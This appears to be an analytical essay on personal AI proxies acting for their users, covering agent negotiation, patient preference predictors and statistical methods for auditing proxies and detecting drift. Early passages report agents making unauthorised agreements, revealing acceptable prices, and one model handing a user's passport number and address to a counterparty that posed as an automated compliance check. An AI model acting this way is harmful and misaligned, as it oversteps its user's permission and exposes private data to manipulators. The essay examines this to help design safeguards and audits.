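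It also doesn't score whether the agent tells the counterparty which terms the person has confirmed, so the four replies about the bicycle remain untested. The closest evidence is that, in up to 20% of episodes, models' messages revealed the price at which the agent may accept without asking, and the counterparty exploited it. The published results also don't count false claims to the counterparty, such as claiming consent that the person never gave.

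For one model, Liu added a program that checked every binding step. It stopped nearly all the unauthorised agreements but did nothing to prevent disclosure, because it didn't read the messages. A designer could partly address disclosure by having software insert a fixed sentence about confirmation, so that the model never writes its own explanation of why it has to ask. The model could still reveal the limit elsewhere. It would also have to refuse direct requests for information. In one episode, the counterparty sent a message posing as an automated compliance check, and Gemma-4-12B replied with its user's passport number and home address.

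### Reasons for doubt that are private

A counterparty may ask why the proxy hasn't answered yet, and the true reason is often something the person would keep to herself. For example, the proxy may be unsure whether to accept a panel invitation because she complained about the last panel for a week, or a dinner invitation because a former colleague will be there.

In *It's My Agent, Not Me*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this kind of information people want an agent to pass on. They gave 169 US adults about ten scenarios each, from a set of 60, in which someone shares private information. For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. In a scenario about a survivor of partner violence, the least revealing version mentioned an unnamed friend who was settling into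 a healthier routine, and the most revealing gave her name, the park where she jogs and the group whose meeting she had attended.

In half of the conditions, a person sent the message, and in the other half, the sender's AI agent wrote and sent it automatically. Participants took the role of the sender, the recipient or the person the information was about. They accepted fewer versions of the message as the detail and identifying information increased. They were less tolerant of identifying information when an AI agent shared it, but the same wasn't true of detail. In an exploratory analysis, recipients of other people's information were more willing to accept detailed but anonymous messages from an AI agent than from a human.

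This suggests a risk for a proxy that learns from its owner's correspondence. She may have told several friends exactly why she avoids the former colleague, and a proxy trained on those emails could treat the reason as fit to share. But people seem to set a stricter limit for an agent than for themselves, at least on names. The study compared different groups of people judging invented scenarios, so it doesn't show how far any one person's limit shifts. Guo and colleagues also chose scenarios that already violated common privacy norms, so the difference might be smaller for everyday messages.

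The organiser needs to know only that the answer is provisional and when a final one will come. The proxy can give the reasons to its owner instead, since only the owner can correct them.

### When nobody can ask the person

A patient who is unconscious or has advanced dementia can't confirm what they want, so doctors usually turn to a surrogate, often a relative, who is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Surrogates get this wrong in about a third of cases, according to earlier research that *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* cites, and many find the task very stressful.

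*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal for a Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. This is a language model that would be fine-tuned on material such as a patient's emails, health records and questionnaire answers to predict what the patient would want. Two of the paper's co-authors, Annette Rid and David Wendler, had earlier suggested predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar demographics, but critics objected that this would ignore the patient's own values.

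Several small tests give an idea of how accurate such predictors might be. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, 15 people in Singapore trained ACPAgent, an agent built on GPT-4o, to decide for them whether doctors should attempt resuscitation. In five scenarios ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, they agreed with the agent 86.7% of the time (65 of 75 decisions). P4-DT, a digital twin from 2026, reached 81.7% in a test with 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, compared with the 68% its paper cites for human surrogates. Earp and colleagues report up to 70.6% for an earlier prototype that used other machine-learning methods.

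*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients built from real people's responses, and it correctly predicted 70.5% of their choices. It was right 53% of the time when given 5 sample answers from a patient and 64% when given 10, after which accuracy levelled off.

The two highest figures are very uncertain because they come from only 15 and 12 participants. ACPAgent's scenarios also differed so much in severity that a program that knew nothing about the participants might have agreed with many of them by recommending resuscitation in the mild cases and advising against it in the severe ones. Without a comparison to such a program, the 86.7% doesn't show how much the agent had learned about each person. The 68% for surrogates comes from earlier research, which may have asked easier or harder questions.

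Earp and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' experiment with a thousand people as evidence that a model can predict preferences with about 85% accuracy. That figure is normalised, and the twins' actual match rate was about 69%. This is close to what surrogates achieve, though on very different questions.

All these tests relied on people who could still answer. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate a prediction about an incapacitated patient, because the patient may die or may recover with changed views. They propose testing predictors and surrogates on the same hypothetical cases, and following people who are close to losing capacity. A predictor's confidence may still be well calibrated for healthy people imagining a coma but badly calibrated for an actual incapacitated patient, and no later answer from the patient will correct it.

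### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that a personalised predictor fails whether or not it has good data. If the patient's messages contain a relevant statement, the family and doctors would do better to read that statement. If the messages contain no such statement, the model fills the gap with patterns from other people and presents the result as the patient's view.

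Her example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice had told a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than living like that on a machine. The predictor might be right about what she wants, but its answer would leave out the date, the friend and the long conversation around the remark. In a second version, Alice had never written anything relevant, and the predictor still outputs that she wants to stay on life support.

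In a third version, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin. More recently, she told a friend in private that she had begun to doubt this, but she still repeated the teaching to her family. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat whatever occurs most often in the data, which here is the teaching Alice had begun to doubt.

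She proposes a search tool instead, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would search the patient's messages and list the relevant statements for and against a treatment, word for word, each with its date, source and a link. If it found nothing, the family would see an empty list. This is again a statement of evidence, but given to the family instead of the patient.

Marchegiani notes that the retriever can reveal an affair, a patient's sexuality or a friend's secrets to the family, and suggests that someone bound by confidentiality could check the results first. The retriever also leaves the family to weigh contradictory remarks, but she sees this as an advantage because a single confident answer would hide the conflict.

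Earp and colleagues were answering earlier critics, but some of their replies apply to her argument. They say that whether a fine-tuned model falls back on what most people think depends on how engineers train it, and that only experiments can settle the question. They also expect a predictor to give reasons that people can evaluate, such as an email about a friend's father who had a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to live in that state. A system that reliably cited real emails would come close to Marchegiani's retriever, but one that wrote its own reasons could invent the email, so the reasons must be linked to their sources.

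Her argument is strongest where the record holds either a clear statement or nothing, but much evidence about a person lies in between. Hundreds of small choices about risk, pain and independence might together support a prediction that no single message does, and a list of quotations wouldn't combine them. No one has yet shown that a model can combine such choices to predict medical decisions. If one can, the family would still need to know that the prediction rests on indirect clues.

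The two sides also disagree about whether a correct prediction is enough. Marchegiani describes an objection by the ethicist Annoni, who holds that respecting patients' autonomy means following what they decided for themselves, and that even an accurate guess about their preferences is no substitute. The objection resembles the earlier problem of the cousin's loan, where the proxy predicted with near certainty that its owner would agree but didn't have her permission.

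### Keeping a human surrogate

Some critics want relatives to remain in charge because they may know things about the patient that no record contains. Earp and colleagues answer that surrogates often predict patients' wishes badly despite this knowledge. They would still keep surrogates involved. The predictor would inform surrogates and doctors, who could add what they know.

Comparing a predictor's answer with a surrogate's can show doctors which decisions they can be more confident in and which need more discussion. Suppose the predictor is right 82% of the time and the surrogate 68% of the time, on yes-or-no decisions and with independent errors. They will agree on about 62% of the decisions, and their shared answer will be right 91% of the time. When they disagree, the predictor will be right only 68% of the time. In practice their errors probably overlap, which makes the comparison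 less informative. It adds nothing if the surrogate sees the prediction first and simply adopts it, so the surrogate should write down an opinion before looking.

On the other hand, Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that surrogates and doctors might feel morally or legally bound to follow a very accurate predictor. They could then no longer choose what seemed best for the individual patient. The tool might also make the decision more distressing for relatives, even though it was partly meant to ease their burden. Marchegiani adds that a predictor should not write in the patient's voice, because its familiarity can upset the family and make a guess sound like the patient's own words.

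Keeping the surrogate doesn't help people who don't have one. Six of the 15 people who trained ACPAgent couldn't name anyone they trusted to decide for them. Earp and colleagues find it hard to imagine a better way to approximate such patients' wishes than a predictor, but they add that these patients are especially vulnerable and need institutional safeguards. ACPAgent's participants imagined several roles for the agent, including a teaching tool, a legal tool to defend their wishes, and a proxy whose decisions a human must approve.

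The proxy could also ask most of its questions while the person can still answer. Earp and colleagues welcome Ballantyne and Style's suggestion that the model draft an advance directive (a document setting out a person's wishes for later treatment) for the person to correct and approve. The NUS Medicine project page *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from the National University of Singapore, cites the ACPAgent result and describes a "co-pilot" for this kind of conversation. It would show the values behind each recommendation and point out where the person's answers conflict.

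An approved draft avoids Marchegiani's dilemma because the person has made the decision. But it can go out of date if the person doesn't revise it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* reports that many people don't know they can update such documents, and that doctors often can't access forms completed elsewhere.

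## How should proxy and person be compared over time?

Like an advance directive, a proxy can go out of date unless someone regularly checks it against the person by giving both the same decisions to make and comparing their answers. This comparison can easily mislead, because the person may copy the proxy's answer, one month's decisions may be harder than another's, or the sample may leave out the decisions that went wrong.

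### One round of the comparison

Suppose the woman in Lisbon compares her choices with her proxy's once a month. A sound round has six steps:

1. For every decision it faces that month, the proxy records its choice, its confidence and whether it would ask her.
2. Ordinary software then picks 15 of these decisions at random and adds ten fixed questions, which return every month. The proxy answers those too.
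3. She answers all 25 without seeing the proxy's choices or confidence.
4. A week later, she and the proxy both answer five of the questions again.
5. The software stores the version of the underlying model, its settings, and a copy of the data the proxy held about her.
6. Only then does she see where the proxy disagreed with her, and she rates how much each disagreement would have mattered.

The fixed questions make the months comparable, because a fall in agreement on them can't come from harder questions. But she may remember her earlier answers, and the proxy may learn them unless the software keeps them out of the proxy's data. The new questions avoid both problems and cover what is happening in her life now.

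*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) used a survey that asked the same 44 questions in 2025 and 2026. The ranking of the average answers barely changed (a correlation of 0.98). A model's predictions for new questions correlated with the real averages at only 0.71, so changing opinions are unlikely to explain the model's errors. But averages can stay stable while individuals change in opposite directions, so checking a proxy for drift requires asking its own person the same questions over time.

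The repeated questions measure her test-retest agreement. Five a month give 60 pairs of answers in a year, enough to estimate an agreement of 80% to within about 10 percentage points. The proxy also has to answer each of these questions twice, because models can be less consistent than people. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people who answered the same questions ten days apart moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. People simulated with the model Qwen, using several standard methods, did so in 14.9% to 18.1% of cases. If such a proxy were asked once a month, some changes in its answers would be noise.

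The log matters because a commercial model can change without its user doing anything. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed markedly on several tasks within a few months. For digital twins of patients, *LifeLong Digital Twin* (2026) proposes keeping versions of the evidence so that researchers can see which information went into each prediction. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) proposes running an updated model of a person alongside a frozen earlier version and giving both the same new observations.

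### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose a person's proxy faces 1,000 decisions. It asks her about 200 and makes the other 800 alone, getting 8% of those wrong. If she compares answers only when the proxy asks, she never sees these 64 errors, which are the ones that reached other people in her name. If they doubled to 128, the comparisons on the 200 could look exactly the same.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail decisions, the example that Lakkaraju and colleagues used in 2017. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether that person would have returned to court, so the records show outcomes only for the people judges released. The same problem arises with the proxy, because its own confidence determines which of its choices she gets to check.

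More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on the observed cases has to extrapolate to the others, and may do so wrongly. The usual corrections assume that every case has some chance of receiving a label. For an exact estimate, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) still needs this assumption, and also needs labels to be missing at random given the recorded data.

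Audit questions make both assumptions true by design, because software picks the decisions at random with known probabilities. This works only for decisions the software could have picked. If it never wakes her for an audit, the results don't cover urgent offers at night, such as one that arrives at one in the morning and expires at three.

### Weighting the audit questions

If the software audits each of the 800 decisions with a probability of 5%, she answers about 40 extra questions and finds about three errors. Each of these stands for 20, since the software picks only one decision in 20. If πᵢ is the chance of picking decision i, and eᵢ is 1 if the proxy's choice was wrong and 0 if it was right, then

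estimated number of errors = sum of eᵢ/πᵢ over the audited decisions

Each error enters the sum with probability πᵢ and has weight 1/πᵢ when it does, so it adds exactly 1 on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning it would average 64 over many repetitions.

A single estimate can still be far off. Finding two, three or four errors gives an estimate of 40, 60 or 80, and there is a 4% chance of finding none at all. The standard deviation of the estimate is 35. More audits narrow the range, but slowly:

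| Audited out of 800 | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 2% to 20% |
| 100 | 8 | 4% to 15% |
| 200 | 16 | 5% to 13% |

With 40 audits, she can rule out an error rate of 25%, but can't tell 4% from 16%.

The weights are essential when she combines the audits with her answers to the proxy's questions. Suppose the proxy's hidden guess was right for 120 of the 200 questions it asked. Adding the about 37 correct choices among the 40 audits gives 157 matches in 240 answers, or 65%. But the proxy's true agreement with her over all 1,000 decisions is 86%, because it also matched her on 736 of the other 800. Counting each audit 20 times and each question once gives the right figure on average.

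The software can also audit costly decisions more often. Suppose 100 of the 800 decisions are purchases, and it audits 20 of them and 20 of the other 700. Each audited purchase then represents 5 purchases, and each of the other audited decisions represents 35. If she finds two errors among the audited purchases and one among the other audited decisions, the estimate is 2 × 5 + 1 × 35 = 45 errors. Weighting all the audits equally would give 60.

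*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar scheme for researchers who use a model to label records. These researchers commonly check only the records the model has flagged, so they don't find the cases it missed. The paper recommends also checking a weighted random sample of the rest, and its test gives a verdict only when the data allow one. In one setting, a pilot of 400 records contained only four missed cases and the test gave no verdict, but it did give one with a pilot of 1,500.

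The proxy's confidence can make the estimate more precise. It implies a number of errors across all 800 decisions, which the audits then correct. If the proxy's confidence averages 95%, it implies 40 errors overall and two among the 40 audited decisions. If she finds three, the one extra error counts 20 times, and the estimate becomes 40 + 20 = 60. This is a form of prediction-powered inference, the method Wang and colleagues use to correct survey averages. Simple weighting gives the same answer here. Using the proxy's confidence narrows the interval only if the proxy is less confident in the choices it gets wrong.

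### Letting the audits set the threshold

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weights to decide how often a system should consult a human. Like Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, their simplest method combines a confidence threshold with random spot checks, here with a small probability γ. When a consultation reveals an error, the threshold changes by

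η(1 − π − α)/π

Here π is the chance of consulting on that decision, α is the share of all wrong choices that may escape review, and η is the step size. The threshold doesn't change when the choice was right.

With α = 0.2 and γ = η = 0.05, an error found in a spot check raises the threshold by 0.75. An error found below the threshold, where the system always consults the person, lowers it by only 0.01. A single spot check that happens to find an error would therefore make the proxy ask about nearly everything until 75 errors among its questions had brought the threshold back down.

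The method guarantees that the share of errors escaping review differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of wrong choices. In the example, n is 144 (the 64 errors plus the 80 wrong guesses among the proxy's questions), so the bound is 28 percentage points. A step of 0.005 would make the jumps ten times smaller, but the bound would exceed 100 points and guarantee nothing.

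Gibbs and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method can shrink both the excess errors and the excess reviews faster than in proportion to T^(−1/3), where T is the number of decisions. At that rate, halving them takes eight times as many decisions. The share of errors that escaped review was usually close to the target in tests on streams of hundreds or thousands of decisions. One such decision was whether a chatbot's reply to a harmful request was safe. None of the tests concerned one person's preferences, and the method assumes that the human reviewer is always right.

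If she gives a mistaken answer one time in fifty, some of the disagreements are her errors rather than the proxy's, and the weighted estimate would average about 77 errors instead of 64. The repeated questions help measure this effect.

### What to measure

The 1,000 decisions divide into four groups:

| | Proxy's choice matched hers | Proxy's choice differed |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy acted alone | 736 | 64 missed deferrals |
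| Proxy asked | 120 needless questions | 80 useful questions |

A missed deferral is a decision the proxy got wrong instead of passing to her. Here the proxy failed to pass on 64 of the 144 decisions it would have got wrong, or 44%. It also asked her needlessly about 120 of the 856 it would have got right, or 14%. Some needless questions are unavoidable when mistakes have serious consequences, but a rise in their rate is a problem if missed deferrals don't fall.

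The proxy's agreement with the person should be compared with two baselines. The first is the person's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), which proposes tests for AI copies of particular people, requires comparing the copy with the person's own repeated answers over the same period, never with a single reference answer. The second is a prediction that uses no information about the person. *Probable but Not Valid* uses one such baseline, the share of other people who gave each answer.

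The severity of disagreements can matter more than their number. If 60 of the 64 errors are sales webinars that cost 4 euros each and the other four are flights that cost 400 euros each, the flights are 6% of the errors but 87% of the loss. The loss could therefore grow even as the error count falls. Where a mistake has no obvious price, such as a reply that offends a friend, her ratings in the last step of each round can replace the euro figures.

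The comparison should also check the proxy's confidence against the outcomes, using the calibration error and Brier score described earlier, with the same weights as the error count. Each measure should be calculated separately for invitations, purchases, messages and other types of decision, because a proxy can be reliable about one type and unreliable about another. The number of audits limits how finely she can divide the results. Forty audits spread evenly over five types leave eight for each, and even eight matches out of eight are compatible with an error rate of 31%.

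### Why approval is weaker evidence

Letting the proxy act and asking her afterwards whether she was happy with the result would be easier, but it can miss wrong actions. If the proxy has already accepted a dinner, she may approve because cancelling would be awkward, although she would have declined if it had asked first. She may also approve without reading, or not notice a mistake. If she catches only half of the wrong actions she reviews, 40 reviews reveal fewer than two on average, and the weighted estimate falls from 64 to 32. Weighting can't correct this, because it accounts only for which decisions she saw.

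*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had students use the agent OpenClaw on prepared tasks and rate it after each one. Such ratings can show whether people trusted the agent and felt in control, but not whether it did what they would have done themselves.

Seeing a machine's answer can also change a person's own answer. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, two of the 15 participants revised their preferences after disagreeing with ACPAgent, the care-planning agent they were training. In a different field, *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) had eight people check an automated judge without seeing its verdicts, and the results differed greatly from those of an earlier check in which the verdicts were visible. The eight had shorter instructions than the judge and often disagreed with one another, so hiding the verdicts may not explain the difference.

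A more direct test is to tell someone that they chose an option they had rejected. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did this with 50 people who were comparing pairs of texts and explaining their preferences. If the woman in Lisbon agreed in advance, her software could similarly add a few invented wrong actions to the list she reviews. The more of these she approved, the less her approval of the real actions would prove.

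Asking the person to approve the proxy's answer does have one advantage, because that answer may account for a calendar clash she forgot. Her blind answer captures her present choice, but if she changes it after seeing the proxy's reasons, the new answer may be closer to her considered choice. The software should therefore record her answer before she sees the proxy's and again afterwards, and keep both.

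### The same change for different users

A monthly comparison follows one person, but a model update reaches many users. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* that the update's effect depends on what each user's agent has stored. If an outside program changes how it accepts requests, an agent with little history may fail once and recover, while one that has stored old instructions and built routines on them may fail across many tasks.

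They propose making the same change to agents with different histories and measuring the damage for each user. A test has to meet four conditions:

- something changes at a known time;
- the agent keeps its memory and other stored data across the change;
- the test measures effects on parts of the agent that didn't change themselves;
- the test repeats the same change with different users' stored data.

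None of the 15 published tests they examined met all four. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it holds the change fixed while varying the agent's memory system. It runs simulated users through 99 sessions covering four months and replays the same five scripted preference changes to every memory system.

One of Qian and colleagues' measures is the user-conditioned regression rate, the share of tasks the agent used to get right for this user and now gets wrong. Suppose the proxy matches the woman in Lisbon on 20 of 25 stored questions both before and after an update, but four earlier matches are now wrong and four earlier errors are now right. Its agreement is still 80%, but the regression rate is 4/20, or 20%. The four new errors may concern things she had stopped checking because the proxy always got them right. Replaying the questions requires the log of her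 stored data, because otherwise the data may have changed along with the model.

Another measure is how many relevant decisions the agent needs before it is reliably right again. Suppose reliably right means right three times in a row, and the agent's results after she changes jobs are wrong, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right. The count is five, because the streak starts at the fifth decision. The paper is a proposal and reports no results with real users. A program can check the answers to its tasks, whereas testing a proxy requires the person to supply the answers.

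### Studies that followed real people

Hardly any studies have followed a proxy and the person it represents for months. *Identity from the Outside* reports no known study in which judges interacted with an AI copy of someone over weeks or months to see when they could tell it from the original. It proposes experiments lasting up to six months, with strangers, colleagues, and close friends or relatives as judges. The judges would say separately whether the copy seems to be a machine, a bad imitation, or drifting from the person. Existing studies each cover part of this design.

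*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) followed 160 people for 13 weeks but gave them no proxies. Participants completed seven surveys, each with the same 52 questions about everyday preferences. Each time, they also named an event planned for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again in the next survey. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Counting moves of one point or more raises this to 69.6%, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a change.

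These figures also include any ordinary inconsistency in how people use the scale. Comparing them with ratings from people whose event was cancelled could help separate this inconsistency from real change. The participants were mostly under 40, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, so other groups may change more or less often. Li and colleagues used the results to build simulated users, then tested 25 models on them.

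Other researchers built the twins after the people had already answered. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave three models Dutch panel members' answers from before 2023 and had them predict the same people's later answers. On the panel's regular questions, the models matched 49% to 54% of the answers, compared with 48% for GPT-5.4 without personal data. This tests whether old data still predict a person, but it tests each twin only once.

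Zhang and Ma compared AI twins with real people across 16 rounds of a survey taken during the COVID-19 pandemic. Giving the models the date and information about what was happening at the time didn't consistently improve their accuracy. A proxy given the current date may likewise fail to predict how events have changed the person it represents.

In *Tailored to you* (2026), real people asked a personalised chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some had a version that remembered earlier sessions. The study measured how the chatbot affected its users, not whether it could predict their choices.

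According to *AdaptArena* (2026), tests of personalised agents rarely follow real users for long because this is expensive, hard to scale and hard to reproduce, since every user's interactions differ in length and content. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (2025) also argues for testing agents over many sessions, but proposes simulated users whose preferences change. But the burden on real participants need not be prohibitive. The people in *HorizonBench* each gave about 519 ratings in 13 weeks, while the monthly comparison for the woman in Lisbon needs 360 answers in a year.

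## How many disagreements show that the proxy has drifted?

Suppose the software puts three randomly chosen decisions a week to the woman in Lisbon, and her proxy has so far matched her on 85% of them. One week it misses two of the three. This would happen by chance about three times a year, so it is weak evidence of drift. Running a formal test every week doesn't help, because if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 52 independent tests have a 93% chance of at least one in a year when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95⁵²).

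Testing all the answers collected so far, instead of only the latest three, lowers that figure because successive tests share data. But anyone who keeps repeating such a test will eventually get a false alarm, as Farran points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026). Ordinary tests are valid only if the number of answers is fixed in advance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, describe a weather forecaster who plans to check a year of forecasts and notices a strong bias after six months. A test at that point isn't valid because she chose the moment after seeing the data, but if she waits, an opposite bias in the second half of the year may hide the problem.

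*Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect using streams of language-model evaluations. Among streams that had not drifted, a rolling test, which the paper calls the industry default, raised a false alarm on 75% of those from one dataset and 67% of those from another. A test designed for repeated checks raised a false alarm on about 3%.

### Betting against the proxy

Tests that allow repeated looks at the data work like a series of bets. The person being represented starts with 1 euro of imaginary money and bets against the claim that the proxy matches her at least 85% of the time. The odds are set so that she can't expect to gain if the claim is true, so a large gain is evidence against it.

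Each bet multiplies her money by a factor called an e-value, which is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is true. The running product of these factors, which is her money at any moment, is called a test martingale. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the chance that this product ever reaches 1/α is at most α if the claim is true. An alarm that sounds when the product reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely, however often she looks and however long the test runs.

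To bet that agreement has fallen to 75%, she multiplies the product by

- 0.75/0.85, or about 0.88, each time the proxy matches her;
- 0.25/0.15, or about 1.67, each time it doesn't.

If the true agreement rate is 85%, the average factor is 0.85 × (0.75/0.85) + 0.15 × (0.25/0.15) = 1. If the true agreement rate is higher, the average is below 1.

Six disagreements in a row would set off the alarm, since 1.67⁶ is about 21. In a more mixed record, it takes this many:

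| Audit answers so far | Disagreements expected at 85% agreement | Disagreements that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.5 | 11 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 100 | 15 | 25 |
| 156 (one year) | 23.4 | 36 |

If agreement really is 75%, the logarithm of the product grows by an average of 0.0338 per answer (0.75 × ln 0.882 + 0.25 × ln 1.667). The alarm sounds when the logarithm reaches ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 89 answers, or some 30 weeks at three answers a week. Chance can make the wait much longer, and in roughly one case in six the alarm wouldn't sound within a year.

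The delay depends mostly on the size of the drop:

| True agreement | Answers needed | Time at three a week |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1,470 | 9 years |
| 75% | 89 | 30 weeks |
| 60% | 23 | 8 weeks |
| 50% | 16 | 5 weeks |

The first row is so slow partly because she made the wrong bet. Betting on 80% instead of 75% would cut the wait to about 330 answers, or just over two years. She doesn't know the size of the drop in advance, but she can split her euro equally between bets on 80%, 75% and 60%. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, as Henzi, Puke and colleagues note in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2022), so the alarm can stay at 20. Splitting the euro leaves her with at least a third of what she would have had by putting it all on any one of the three bets, so the alarm takes at most 32 more answers if agreement has fallen to 75%.

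### If the change comes late

The product shrinks while the proxy is doing well. After a year at 85% agreement, it would typically be about 0.01. If agreement then fell to 75%, the product would have to grow two-thousandfold, which would take about 226 answers, or 75 weeks.

CUSUM, a method that goes back to Page's work in 1954, avoids this by starting again from 1 whenever the product falls below 1. A related method, the restarted sum, adds up the products from every possible starting date:

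Dₜ = (1 + Dₜ₋₁) × factorₜ

These methods can use the same betting factors. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) notes that CUSUM can be built from processes of this kind. But a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designer can only limit how often that happens. With an alarm level of 20, the restarted sum guarantees an average of at least 20 answers before a false alarm, which is less than seven weeks for the woman in Lisbon. To guarantee an average of at least a year, she would have to raise the level to 156. She would then detect a fall to 75% after about 50 answers on average, or about 17 weeks, however late the fall began. This is faster than the 30 weeks for a single product, but she would have to accept a false alarm about once a year.

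If she knows when a change may have happened, she doesn't need restarts. For example, when the company behind the model announces an update, the software can start a new running product at 1 that day.

Bayesian changepoint detection starts with a prior probability of change and revises it after each answer. Suppose an update to the proxy either leaves agreement at 85% or lowers it to 75%. The product is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds of a drop. If one update in ten causes a drop, a product of 20 turns odds of 1 to 9 into 20 to 9, or a probability of 69%. If half of all updates cause a drop, the same product gives 95%. A probability is easier to act on than an alarm, but its accuracy depends on the prior, and if the date of the change is unknown, that needs a prior too.

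### Testing the confidence

A similar bet can test calibration. Henzi and colleagues put the confidence P that the proxy stated for each decision in place of the fixed 85%. If she bets that the true chance of being right is q, the factor is q/P when the proxy is right and (1 − q)/(1 − P) when it is wrong. With q set 10 percentage points below the stated confidence, the factors are:

| Stated confidence | Factor if right | Factor if wrong |
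|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.89 | 3.00 |
| 80% | 0.88 | 1.50 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 1.25 |

A wrong choice made with 95% confidence triples the evidence, while one made with 60% confidence adds only a quarter.

This test detects the drift that a test of agreement misses. In the earlier example, an update raised the proxy's confidence to 90% on all ten invitations, but the proxy still got only seven right. Those ten answers bring the product to about 3.5. If the pattern continues, the product reaches 20 after about 24 answers, or eight weeks.

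The method also avoids sorting predictions into confidence bands. Henzi and colleagues applied the usual banded test to predictions of credit card defaults in Taiwan. For a single set of predictions, the p-value ranged from 0 to 0.91 depending on how they drew the bands, so an analyst could have chosen bands to support almost any conclusion. Their own test gave clear evidence of miscalibration, though in simulations it detected it less often than the banded test.

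Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, recommends tests that react only to overconfidence, as the bets in the table do. This suits a proxy, which does more harm when it is overconfident than when it is underconfident. Valentin tried such a monitor on a simulated robot that estimated its own position but didn't know that it was slowly drifting off course. Each setting had 20 runs of 500 steps, with the alarm at 20:

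| Strength of the drift | Runs with an alarm | Median step of the first alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 0 of 20 | none |
| Baseline | 3 of 20 | about 330 |
| Twice the baseline | 9 of 20 | about 143 |

Even when drift was strongest, the monitor missed the drift in 11 runs, and the median of 143 answers covers only the runs where the alarm sounded. At three answers a week, 143 answers take 48 weeks and 500 take more than three years. Detection was slow partly because the monitor checked a random direction at each step, often one where the error was small. Valentin also warns that betting on the wrong alternative can delay or prevent detection.

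### Too confident overall, or no longer informative

Confidence can go wrong in two ways that call for different repairs. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, separates them with a standard formula, applied here to a proxy:

log-odds of being right = α + β × log-odds of the stated confidence

A perfectly calibrated proxy has a level of α = 0 and a slope of β = 1. If α falls, the odds that a choice is correct drop below the stated odds by the same factor for every choice. If β falls, high confidence becomes weaker evidence that a choice is correct, and at β = 0 the proxy's confidence is unrelated to whether its choice is correct.

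| Stated confidence | True rate if the level halves the odds | True rate if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 43% | 55% |

Someone who checked only the choices with 80% confidence couldn't tell a fall in level from a fall in slope. A fall in level needs one correction to all the values, while a fall in slope means that the proxy has become worse at recognising which decisions to refer to the person.

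Xu tests the slope separately by taking the number of errors as given and checking which choices were wrong. Suppose the proxy makes one choice with 95% confidence and another with 60%, and exactly one is wrong. Whatever the level, the chance that the error is the 60% choice is 93% if the slope is 1 and 78% if it is 0.5. An error on the 95% choice therefore multiplies the odds that the slope is 0.5 rather than 1 by about 3, and an error on the 60% choice multiplies them by 0.84.

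Xu's data were mortgages from the US company Freddie Mac, and the models predicted which borrowers would repay early. Testing began in January 2016, and the monitor of the level raised an alarm in January 2018 for both a model retrained every year and one frozen in 2015. The running product for the slope never reached 20 for either model, but a separate rule that looks for changes in the slope signaled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018. That rule guarantees only an average of 20 months between false alarms, but when Xu simulated the same period with a constant slope, the rule raised an alarm less than 2% of the time.

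In another simulation, the slope fell from 1 to 0.55. A CUSUM on the scores detected this after a median of 16 months, and Xu's restarted sum after a median of 45. But the CUSUM raised an alarm on 81% of the simulated paths where only the level had changed, while the restarted sum raised none. Xu's simulated portfolios had 4,000 loans a month, while one person gives perhaps a dozen audit answers, so a test of the slope is realistic only with data from many users.

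### PITMonitor and the older detectors

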